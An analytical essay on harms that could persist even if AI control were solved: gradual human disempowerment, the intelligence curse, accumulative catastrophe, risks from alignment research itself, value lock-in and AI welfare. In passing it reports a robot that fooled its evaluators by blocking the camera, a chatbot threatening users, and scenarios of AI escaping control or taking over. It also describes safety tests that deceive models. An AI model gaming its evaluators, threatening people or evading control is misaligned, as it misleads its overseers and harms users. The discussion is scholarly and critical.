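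An outsider may find it hard to tell these companies apart, since both sell the same assistant. How they respond to the evidence is more informative. A company that changes its training even though ratings fall was probably not aiming at sycophancy, while one that does nothing has at least accepted it, regardless of its published policy.

Even an assistant that served its user's considered wishes could harm other people. When a user describes a quarrel with a former partner, the assistant hears only one side. If it says the partner was abusive, the partner has no chance to reply and may never know about the conversation. A user who valued fairness would want the assistant to be more cautious, but one who, after careful thought, only wanted support for leaving might not. Control would not protect the partner from that user's assistant.

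## Gradual loss of human influence

Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence over both. If AI did most of what people now do for these institutions, people could slowly lose that influence, even if nobody seized power and no system malfunctioned. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. It is one of the few proposed ways an existential catastrophe might still happen even if every AI system did what its principal intended.

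### How institutions could come to need people less

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the best-known argument that this could happen. It has roughly these steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, attention and consent.
2. AI will replace people in these roles as it becomes cheaper than they are, or better.
3. Competition will favour institutions that replace people over those that do not.
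4. Institutions that depend less on people will feel less pressure to serve them.
5. A loss of influence in one part of society will speed up losses in the others.
6. So people could permanently lose their influence over civilisation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of the argument, summarises how it applies to each part of society. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then decision-makers. In culture, AI-generated material crowds out what people make and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI ends up running an efficient bureaucracy in which citizens hardly participate.

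The links between these systems make the losses hard to resist. In *Position*, a version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kulveit and colleagues consider using state power to protect people's place in the economy. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have a reason to oppose this and could spend some of their profits on influencing policy and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would have more to spend next time. The workers they replaced would have less money and could no longer threaten to strike.

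*Position* also claims that institutions have reliably served human interests "only because" they needed human participation. This is doubtful, and stronger than the argument requires. Many countries pay pensions to people who will never work again and care for people who never could, and moral beliefs and voting surely contribute to that. But the argument still has force if dependence on people provides much of the pressure on institutions to serve human interests, because losing that much pressure could be enough to change how they behave.

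*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Kulveit and colleagues' description of the end state, in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It compares this with three kinds of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes: domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment could include all three, but it seems closest to disenfranchisement, which does not require any system to oppress people.

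*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, people could be permanently disempowered even if they were numerous, prosperous and formally still in authority. Depending on AI would not be enough to count as permanent disempowerment. For example, a city that lets AI run its water supply but could take over again within a month has given up very little influence.

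### Whether the AI systems have to be misaligned

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI. They argue that institutions could stop serving people, and most of their argument holds even if AI systems never disobey anyone. If a bank replaces its analysts with AI that does exactly what the bank wants, the analysts still lose their pay and can no longer threaten to leave. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing such banks has less reason to care whether the former analysts are healthy. A media company that wants people's attention may fill their evenings with AI-made films, and control would not prevent this either, because the system that makes the films may serve the company perfectly.

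The conclusion is harder to reach without misalignment. If every system had a certificate like Onus's, every system would have a principal who could redirect it, so at least some people would keep their influence. Perhaps only a few would, such as heads of state and the owners of AI companies. Most people would then have lost their influence to other people, much as they would after an AI-enabled coup, even if nobody had planned it.

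Alternatively, the principals might keep their authority but find it too damaging to use. A chief executive could order the company's AI to rehire the analysts, and the AI would obey, but the company might then lose its customers to cheaper competitors. If everyone with authority were in this position, nobody would really be directing the economy, even though every machine followed orders. This version most directly challenges the idea that solving the control problem would be enough.

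Other versions of the argument assume more, and Mowshowitz's, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, seems to require a failure of control as well as competition. He expects people who cede more control to AI to win at the expense of those who cede less. He also expects the systems to act with increasing autonomy, often pursuing goals such as making as much money as possible, until no humans are left. But owners who could still redirect their systems would have a strong reason to do so before that happened.

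Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowering conversations with Claude, describe an early stage that could happen with or without a control failure. They expect people working with AI assistants to compete with people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If the assistants led their users to produce work that fit human values less well, but faster, these teams could still outcompete the others. Important work would then drift away from what people value while people were still nominally doing it. Better control would help if users did not want that drift, but not if they accepted it for the sake of speed.

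### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give a more detailed account of why institutions might stop serving people. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power, by voting or credibly threatening to rebel. AI that could do all human work would remove the financial reason and might weaken the political one.

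Drago and Laine compare this to rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens' work. Resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Economists call this the resource curse, and one explanation is that a government with oil money gains little by making its citizens more productive. It needs enough roads and workers to export the oil, but it can neglect schools.

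The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a state spends 40 units a year on schools, hospitals and other services that keep its citizens productive, and earns 70 from their work. The spending brings in 30 more than it costs, so even a selfish government would continue it. If automation then cuts that revenue to 10, the same spending loses 30, and the government's only reasons to continue it are law, votes or goodwill.

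If the state in this example also collects 100 a year in taxes from AI companies, it has 70 left after paying for its citizens, up from 30 before automation. It can afford the schools more easily than before, but it no longer gains financially from them, because it would have 100 left if it didn't pay for its citizens.

The change in incentives might also come without much warning. If revenue from people's work fell from 70 to 50, the state would still gain from spending 40, and a selfish government would behave as before. It would have a reason to stop only when the revenue fell below 40. Real governments spend money on many programmes with different returns, so they would probably cut some long before others.

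The risk of losing votes can keep a government spending even when the spending loses money. Suppose, using invented figures, that staying in office is worth 200 to the government, and that cutting the spending would save 30 but raise its chance of losing the next election by 20 percentage points. The expected political loss would be 40, so the government would keep spending. If it had gained enough influence over the media or the courts that the cut raised the chance by only 10 points, the expected loss would be 20, and it would cut the spending. The example shows why the quality of political institutions matters so much once the financial reason to spend has gone.

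Drago and Laine expect AI to create a stronger resource curse than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives a sensible ruler some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army. AI could keep improving and could do those jobs too.

Drago and Laine argue that companies could still find customers if most people became poor, because they could sell to one another, to governments and to their owners. A mining company could supply a robot factory that supplies the mine, as in the production web. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like oil's in other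 countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

### What happened in countries with oil

Rentier states are some of the most concrete evidence in this debate, though they do not all support the same conclusion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong described them as one of the few empirical examples in *Gradual Disempowerment* and asked for more.

Drago and Laine describe a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades from the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats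 that rulers face. They argue that rulers who believe their people might rebel have a reason to pay for public welfare, as rulers did in Oman and most of the Gulf monarchies.

Drago and Laine do not find this very reassuring. A ruler who pays out of fear can go back to repression when the fear passes, and they think AI would help him detect plots and defeat uprisings. They therefore put more hope in democracy, and Norway is their main example. Its government has put oil revenue into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and the country ranks among the richest and happiest in the world. When it found oil, Norway already had an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press, and it had been a stable democracy since 1905.

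Norway is not the only exception. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, since highly capable AI would arrive after their institutions were in place. Drago and Laine are less hopeful, because few countries are as well governed as Norway, such institutions take a long time to build, and 2024 was the nineteenth year in a row in which freedom declined around the world.

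Resource-rich states, whether well or badly governed, only partly test the argument. Norway shows that a democracy can survive when its government has a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens. But about 70 percent of Norway's government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and much of that presumably depends on people's work. Norwegian workers can still strike, and the army still consists of Norwegians. No democracy has yet had citizens whose work was worth almost nothing. Some of the worst-governed resource states also had other problems. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite enormous mineral wealth. But the country has also had a long history of war and authoritarian rule, and minerals are at most part of the reason for that.

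People might lose influence even if things go well. Drago and Laine's best case under labour-replacing AI is something like a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without capital can affect the wider world. Some people would call this a catastrophe for humanity, and others would happily live there. Whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's prospects lies in people being able to shape their future rather than enjoy it.

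### Smaller harms that add up to a catastrophe

A society that has neglected its people might also become more vulnerable to collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and very large, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event, which excludes the second kind. Kasirzadeh thinks this definition leads people to treat social harms and existential risks as separate subjects, even though one could lead to the other.

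She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and people censor themselves because of surveillance. Automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own over 70 percent of all wealth. Criminals break into household devices and use them in attacks. Then someone uses AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. Markets collapse and riots follow. People no longer trust their governments or one another enough to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

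Little in this scenario requires an AI system to disobey. The criminals, the governments that spy on their citizens and the companies that replace their workers could all be using systems that do what their users intend. Kasirzadeh also includes errors by AI systems, which better control would reduce, but the scenario would be nearly as plausible without them.

Whether steady harm from AI ends in disaster depends largely on how quickly people repair the damage. Suppose that a society starts with a resilience of 100 and can recover from any shock smaller than its current resilience. Each year, AI-related harms reduce its resilience by 5, and the society repairs 10 percent of what it has lost. Its resilience will fall towards 50, where repairs match new damage. A shock of 60, which it could once have survived, would then cause a collapse. If the society repaired 25 percent of its losses each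 year, its resilience would settle at 80 and it would survive the same shock. Kasirzadeh argues that the harms interact in ways that make repair harder. For example, a country whose people distrust all official information will find it harder to respond to a cyberattack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a regional crisis that became global. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread everywhere, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent. Most countries recovered from the pandemic's disruption within a few years, and survivors of a worse disaster might still have books and farmland. The accumulative account therefore makes a strong case that controlled AI could contribute to a global disaster,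 but it does less to explain why humanity would never recover.

### People with faithful advisers

The main objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment is that people would see it coming and stop it. If the control problem were solved, everyone could in principle have a faithful AI adviser that understood politics and economics better than any human expert. It could warn a voter that a proposed law would leave people like her with no bargaining power in ten years, and suggest how to respond. Shareholders and ministers would also want honest reports from the AI systems that ran their organisations. People now hold votes and property, and to lose their influence they would have to give these up against their own advisers' warnings.

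*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post about the paper, asks why people could not deal with such problems as they emerge. The gradual pace makes the danger easy to ignore, but it also gives people time to react. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* on LessWrong goes further and says that corrigibility would solve exactly this problem. A corrigible AI system is, roughly, one that lets people correct it and helps them do so. However, the commenter uses the word in a demanding sense, and a system that keeps its own principal in charge does not obviously keep everyone else in charge.

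*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might handle difficult problems much better. It might even increase people's effective control, as a good lawyer does for a client. On this view, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. This seems right when people can take the decisions back, but the argument is weaker for giving up that power, because people could then do nothing if they had misjudged the AI or its principals.

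The most common reply to the objection about advisers is that following good advice can put people at a competitive disadvantage. Mowshowitz argues that a company that keeps its human staff loses customers. Drago and Laine think a state that taxed AI to pay everyone an income might fall behind its rivals. They cite work by McInnes and colleagues on how competition between states limits which societies survive. When bronze was the best material for weapons, it was scarce, so power went to a small warrior elite. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, and power spread more widely. AI might reverse that change by making a large population militarily useless, and a state could not avoid this just because its citizens understood it.

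Competition is a serious difficulty between states, but less so within a state, where a law can bind every company at once. The cost of supporting people might also become easier to bear. A country that produces 100 units and spends 40 of them supporting its citizens gives up 40 percent of its output. If output grows tenfold and the country doubles its support to 80 units, it gives up only 8 percent. A rival that reinvested everything would still grow faster, and over many years even a small advantage in growth can make it much more powerful. But a country giving up 8 percent would not obviously have to abandon its citizens to survive.

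Another reply is that the advisers serve individuals, while the group as a whole loses influence. Sharma and colleagues note that a person can see reality accurately and act on their own values, yet live in a world that does not reflect those values. The 100 people with obedient assistants were in this position, since nobody gained by being the only one to heed a warning. Climate change is a real example, because scientists have given clear warnings for decades but countries have done less than the warnings call for.

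Elections, however, already solve part of this problem. A worker who refuses to use AI is at a disadvantage even if nobody joins them, but a voter who supports restricting or taxing it gives up nothing if they lose, and if they win, the law binds everyone. Faithful advisers could be very useful here, because voters often lack the time to work out how a policy would affect them. The objection is therefore strongest in a democracy that can make its own rules.

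It also assumes that advisers working for ordinary people would be about as effective as those working for large companies and states. This is a form of the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy that gives others an advantage. It might not hold if a government kept the most capable systems for itself, or forbade the public's advisers to help with strikes and protests. An adviser that always obeyed the law would be a useful safeguard against crime, but under such a ban it would decline to help organise resistance, even after telling its user that the country was in trouble.

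The advisers would also have to win before institutions stopped responding to people. People can vote to recover their influence only while officials still obey election results. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions might become unresponsive without malice. AI systems direct money and attention to whatever is most conspicuous, and human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive compared with the systems. Institutions therefore delegate more decisions to them, and people lose the skill and knowledge needed to challenge the systems, until they cannot challenge them at all.

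This sequence is possible, but each step is less certain than the paper suggests. Courts still use juries, which are slow and expensive, because people value being judged by other people. Officials could practise making decisions without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Faithful advisers would make it easier for citizens to challenge complicated decisions without having to understand every detail themselves.

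*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a formal model of an unfaithful AI adviser that can only give advice, but whose influence over the person it advises can grow over time. In the model, people can lose control to such a system even though it never acts on its own. But this adviser pursues something other than the person's power to achieve their own ends, so solving the control problem might rule out such a system. The result makes the objection depend heavily on advisers being faithful to their users, and not only to the company that supplies them.

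### Resistance and uneven change

People might also resist without any advice from AI. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse, such as job losses that weaken workers and so make further job losses easier. He says they leave out feedback in the other direction, such as job losses that make workers angry enough to organise. In his view, this portrays people as passive onlookers while their society declines.

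Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in film and television during its 2023 strike. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could be more effective than earlier movements because many of the people AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Public beliefs about AI could matter as much as its actual effects. Voters who blame AI for layoffs that had other causes may still vote for parties that promise to restrict it.

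This is a fair criticism of scenarios in which nobody fights back, but history supports it only partly. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Strikes have worked largely because employers needed the strikers. The writers could stop productions in 2023 because studios could not yet make good scripts without them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a time when employers would no longer need workers, and they assume that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolt. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, while people's work is still needed. Early payroll data suggest that AI has so far reduced employment mainly among young people in a limited set of jobs, so most workers still have this leverage.

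Resistance could also be harmful in itself. Jedlička imagines societies divided between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He thinks the most serious disruption may come from this social conflict as well as from the technology. He calls the break that might result a "social singularity", and argues that people's expectations of very advanced AI could cause it before any such system existed. Solving the control problem would not prevent such a conflict, and might bring it sooner if reliable systems replaced people faster.

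Jedlička's other main criticism is that AI will not spread at the same speed everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is global and permanent, but countries have different laws and traditions. The European Union has long protected workers and regulated markets, so it may absorb job losses better than the United States. China's government can direct how companies use AI, although this would do more to preserve the party's influence than the public's. If even one large region kept its people in charge, the loss would not be global, and voters elsewhere could see that an alternative worked. Competition might eventually force that region to give up human control, but how quickly would depend on how much its rivals gained by leaving people out.

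## Harms that a solution could itself bring about

A coup, a price rise or a gradual loss of influence could happen even if people had solved the control problem. A stronger claim is that work on the problem can add to the harm, which might come from unfinished research, from a complete solution, or from what people do with one. Harm from unfinished research may be a reason to finish it, while harm from a complete solution would be a reason not to want one.

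### Research that increases the risk

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe four ways alignment research could make large-scale accidents or misuse more likely. They call a system aligned to the extent that it acts as its developer intended, so alignment in their sense is very close to control. They write mainly for governments and foundations that might fund such research.

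The "relative progress problem" arises when research on the control problem speeds up dangerous abilities more than safeguards. One common training method rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also makes them better at ordinary tasks such as summarising text. A more useful model earns more money, which its developer can spend on building a more capable one.

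Research findings can also be dual-use, meaning they help with both safety and capability. Interpretability research might reveal when a model is deceiving people. But Guest and colleagues cite a team that credited such research with making possible its work on getting models to take in more text at once. Even warnings about AI can make people want to build it, since the warnings imply that it could be very powerful. Worries about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

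Guest and colleagues expect accidental discoveries to matter little, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. Extra profit seems a bigger concern, but companies will do profitable alignment research whether or not a government pays for it. Guest and colleagues therefore want public funders to favour research that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness, such as work on detecting deception, and to have outside experts challenge applicants' claims. They also suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with people who work on safeguards, though they admit this will often be a bad idea because other scientists cannot check or build on findings they have not seen.

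Alignment research can also create a false sense of security. In one experiment, a robot trained to grasp objects learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging it into thinking it had grasped the object. A technique may also work on today's models but fail on more capable ones, and governments could conclude from its early success that they need no further rules. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, though Microsoft could apparently have made it behave better with existing techniques. Guest and colleagues suggest that this failure may have been good for the world, because it did little damage and alerted many people to the problem.

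Some developers may do safety research mainly to look careful, as some companies advertise their concern for the environment. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits, and want researchers to say whether they expect a technique to work on more capable systems. Developers should also keep the ability to change or withdraw a model after release, for instance by offering it as an online service instead of publishing its weights.

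A complete solution to the control problem would justify confidence that AI systems will not act against their principals. But officials who heard about it might also worry less about fraud, coups and monopoly prices, which it would not prevent.

### Safe enough for the developer

The "dangerous valley problem" can arise even if the developer judges the risk correctly. Suppose releasing a system earns its developer 10 units and benefits society as a whole, including the developer, by 20. In a catastrophe, the developer would lose 50 and society 1,000. The table uses these invented figures to show the expected result of releasing the system at three levels of risk.

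| Chance of catastrophe | Result for developer | Result for society | Would the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | −280 | No |
| 15% | 2.5 | −130 | Yes |
| 1% | 9.5 | 10 | Yes |

Research that lowered the risk from 30 to 15 percent would leave society worse off, because the developer would then release the system instead of withholding it. If further research lowered the risk to 1 percent, society would gain from the release.

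The developer in this example gains from a release whenever the risk is below 20 percent, but society gains only when it is below 2 percent. Guest and colleagues suggest requiring licences, so that a regulator can block releases that are good for the developer and bad for everyone else. They also mention a "windfall clause", under which developers give away profits above a very high threshold. If the developer had to give away half of its 10 units, it would gain only when the risk was below 10 percent, so it would hold back the system with a 15 percent risk. The clause would narrow the valley but not remove it. Guest and colleagues also want to limit how many people could release a dangerous system, for example by protecting models from theft.

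A complete solution would take society past the valley, at least for accidents, but it would not solve the "bad principal problem", in which someone uses the solution to align a system with their own harmful aims. Guest and colleagues note that in 2023, anyone with a language model's weights could remove most of its safety features for a few hundred dollars. They recommend restricting access to the weights of the most powerful models and to the large computing clusters that developers need to train new ones. They also suggest using AI to repair weak points in computer networks before criminals attack them.

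Guest and colleagues do not estimate how much harm any of the four problems would do. They regard alignment research as extremely valuable and expect that careful funders can avoid most of the damage. That seems right for governments and foundations, which can choose what to fund, but it is less reassuring about companies, whose decisions about what to research and release create much of the risk.

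### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, defend a more radical conclusion. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to help her climb. The chalk would help her get higher but would not stop her from falling, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

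1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.
5. So people should not adopt safety measures for AI.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They do not object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

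A simple model illustrates the argument. Suppose that AI's power grows by one unit a year, that a failure does damage equal to AI's power at the time, and that the chance of a failure is 50 percent each year. On average, the first failure happens in year 2 and does 2 units of damage. A safety measure that halves the yearly chance delays the first failure to year 4 on average and doubles its average damage.

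The result changes if we count every failure, not just the first. If society recovers each time and AI keeps growing as before, the expected damage over 20 years is 105 units without the safety measure and 52.5 with it.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. According to the objection, we should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They reply that a small early disaster might lead people to protect themselves against larger ones, so the best choice is less obvious when the later disasters are not certain. The Bing episode is a mild example of such learning. But elsewhere they doubt that people can apply the lessons of past failures quickly enough to keep up with AI, which weakens this reply. Their argument is strongest if a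 late failure would be final and an early one would teach people to avoid it.

The first premise limits the argument to partial solutions, because the harm it describes depends on systems eventually escaping their principals' control. If every highly capable system had a reliable certificate like the one in Chan's thought experiment, none would escape that control at any point.

A solution would not have to be perfect from the start. If the yearly chance of failure began at 10 percent and halved every year, the chance of ever having a failure would be only about 19 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so much, because it depends on people and devices that make mistakes, and because each further gain in precision is harder. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while doing damage requires no precision. These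 are good reasons to doubt that anyone will completely solve the control problem, but they do not show that a complete solution would be harmful.

Cappelen and colleagues also worry about misuse, and a certified system could still help someone kill 10,000 people. If such an attack were bound to happen eventually, control might make it worse by encouraging people to build more powerful systems first. But the damage would then come from how people used the solution, and they could reduce it by restricting who had the most powerful systems.

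The third premise is also open to doubt because it assumes that greater safety leads people to build more powerful AI. Competition gives developers a strong reason to do so, but a law could stop them from going beyond a certain level of capability. People could then keep the safety measures without facing a worse failure later.

### Fixing present values in place

A method of shaping AI systems could also do lasting harm by working as intended. Vold and Harris point out that humans have not been reliably kind to one another or to other forms of life. A superintelligence that treated less powerful beings only as well as people do might treat us badly. Giving it only the better of our present values would not remove the problem, because people's views about which values are better change over time. A society that built a superintelligence in 1800 might have given it the views of the time on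 slavery and on whether women should vote.

The danger of locking in society's values comes mainly from value alignment. A system with only intent alignment can change course if its principal changes their mind. But control would also allow a principal to use the system to stop other people from changing those values, for example by silencing critics.

Making a system's values easy to change would also be risky, because they could change for the worse. A system that refused to help with torture would be a weaker safeguard if the next ruler could remove the refusal. Developers might therefore want to make a few prohibitions permanent and leave other moral questions open, though they would still have to choose the right prohibitions.

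Even people who are free to change their values may not improve them. The forum post *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* predicts that people will use aligned AI mostly to increase their own consumption. According to the post, the median American household spent only 3.1 percent of its budget on gifts and charity in 2019. Aligned AI would in effect make people much richer, but the post argues there is little reason to think that wealth makes people much more altruistic. Developers could instead build benevolent AI that works for all of humanity, but few customers would buy it when they could have an assistant that works for them.

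Selfishness is not necessarily harmful. If a household became 100 times richer and kept the same habits, it would give away about three times what it now spends on everything. But its other spending might also do more harm. The author compares this to eating meat. Most people dislike animal suffering but still eat meat because they enjoy it. If AI systems could suffer, and their suffering made them more productive or cheaper to train, people might accept it in the same way. The author therefore calls the moral value of alignment uncertain and "potentially net-negative".

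A commenter replied that people's selfish desires might be easy to satisfy once everyone was much richer, leaving plenty of resources for moral aims. The author answered that people are already much richer than their ancestors but not obviously more generous. That comparison is not decisive, because acting well may also become cheaper. If cultured meat became as good and cheap as ordinary meat, people could stop farming animals without becoming less selfish. The post makes a reasonable case that controlled AI could increase the effects of people's indifference, but it does not establish whether the harm would exceed the benefits. A cruel owner is a simpler case, because better control would help him hurt more beings whether or not cruelty saved him money.

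### Harm to the AI systems themselves

Nobody knows whether any AI systems are or will be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, cites forecasts that give conscious AI at least a 4.5 percent chance of existing in 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. An AI system may not need to be conscious to be a moral patient. Some respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, thought that real goals or desires would be enough for a being's welfare to matter.

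If AI systems do have interests, controlling them may harm them. MINT calls this tension the sharpest conceptual contribution of the recent literature and credits *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (Long, Sebo and Sims, 2025) with a systematic account of it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) explains that safety and welfare may conflict because, for example, many standard safety tests deceive a model about its situation, which might wrong it if it had interests. According to *AI Welfare Risks*, restricting a system's behaviour and training it through rewards (reinforcement learning) could also harm it.

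Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe the problem through a story set in 2080. A company called OpenMind builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Experts have good evidence that she is conscious, and her mental abilities match or exceed those of a normal adult. To test whether she is safe, OpenMind tricks her into believing she has escaped, then watches what she does. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tries again. It makes her feel fear when she has unwanted thoughts, and it deletes many copies of her. By the time the company releases her widely, she and her copies have had billions of years of subjective experience.

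Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which OpenMind may wrong Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, causes her to suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her constantly. It also exploits her work, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any say in the rules she lives under. There might be further harms that humans cannot imagine. Bradley and Saad do not predict that a being like Emma will exist, or claim that developers could never align one ethically. They think developers should delay creating one until they know how to avoid or justify such treatment.

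Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind could not justify its actions as self-defence. Although an unaligned Emma could be dangerous, OpenMind created that danger itself, and many of the copies it deleted were too confused to threaten anyone. Giving Emma a great deal of pleasure to make up for her suffering would not erase the wrong either, just as a person who steals $1,000 from a colleague still wrongs her even if he once helped her get a much larger pay rise. Pleasure for the final Emma also does nothing for the deleted copies.

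Most of these wrongs come from trying to make Emma safe. A complete solution might prevent some of them, because developers who already knew how to build a reliable system would have less need to deceive, confine and repeatedly retrain it. But it would not stop the people who used Emma from mistreating her. In the story, OpenMind prepares special editions of Emma for armies and totalitarian governments, and reliable obedience would make her more attractive to them.

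### Whether a willing servant is wronged

A defender of control can reply that developers could build systems that want to serve, which would be the natural result of successful alignment. If Emma loves preparing tax returns, giving her that work may be no worse than letting a sheepdog herd sheep.

Bradley and Saad object that Emma never freely consented, even if she says she is happy in her work. OpenMind made her willing through suffering, deception and brainwashing, and it has complete power over her. If a kidnapper treated a person this way until she wanted to stay, we would not think her new wish justified keeping her.

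The objection is strong in Emma's case because OpenMind removed wishes she already had, including a wish to leave. It is weaker for a system that wanted to serve from the start, since nobody had to override an earlier wish, and humans do not choose their first desires either. A stronger objection to such a system would be that its makers had prevented it from ever reconsidering what it wants. OpenMind, for example, gives Emma an aversion to thinking about her own values, so her willingness to serve is weak evidence of what she would want if she could think freely.

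Developers could let a system reflect and refuse, which would make its consent more meaningful. But it might then decide to stop serving, so the person it serves could no longer be sure of controlling it. For a being with a humanlike mind, complete control therefore conflicts with free consent. The conflict may not arise for a simpler being that, like a sheepdog, could not reconsider its purpose. Willingness also does not answer every other objection, because a willing servant can still suffer, and its owner can still deceive or delete it.

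One way to avoid the conflict would be to build systems that are not moral patients. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes designing AI to be non-conscious, partly because people could then shut it down, reset its memory or test it harshly with fewer moral objections. But developers would need to know what makes a system conscious. And if desires alone are enough for moral standing, a non-conscious system could still have moral standing. Bradley and Saad also doubt that avoiding the creation of AI moral patients is a realistic or lasting option.

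Even if some systems are moral patients, safety and welfare do not always conflict. *Understand, align, cooperate* accepts real tensions between them but argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect people. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that states resembling welfare could affect how a system behaves whether or not they matter morally, so safety researchers have their own reason to study them. Some respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* suggested that giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts could benefit those systems and also reduce the risk of human extinction.

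Leaving the control problem unsolved might not help AI systems either. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* reports Carl Shulman's argument that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI systems than human control. The systems that took power might have no more concern for other AI systems than for people. If so, concern for AI welfare would be a reason to treat systems better while solving the control problem, and perhaps to delay building the ones most likely to be conscious. It would not be a reason to let any of them escape control.

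## Whether controlled AI could fix the remaining problems

Even a perfect solution to the control problem would leave the problems of fraud, coups, pollution and lost jobs. But people with such a solution would also have very capable systems that did what they asked, and they could ask for help with those problems. If the help were good enough, solving the control problem would be nearly enough to prevent harm.

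The best case for this view combines three arguments. First, people could delegate the remaining problems to AI. Second, people with ordinary values could keep their share of influence by copying whatever their rivals do with AI. Third, even if neither worked completely, control would still deserve priority, because people could correct most other mistakes later.

### Asking AI for a remedy

The argument from delegation has roughly these steps:

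1. Highly capable AI would be better than people at designing policies, institutions and defences.
2. If people could control it, it would design these whenever its principals asked.
3. Principals with enough influence would ask, and would put the designs into practice.
4. So controlled AI would prevent or repair most of the remaining harm.

This argument is quite persuasive for many harms. A competition authority could have AI test thousands of possible rules on simulated markets until it found one that stopped pricing algorithms from keeping prices high. A hospital could have AI repair its software before criminals found the weak points. Authorities often fail at such tasks because they lack expertise or staff, and AI would supply the expertise and do the work.

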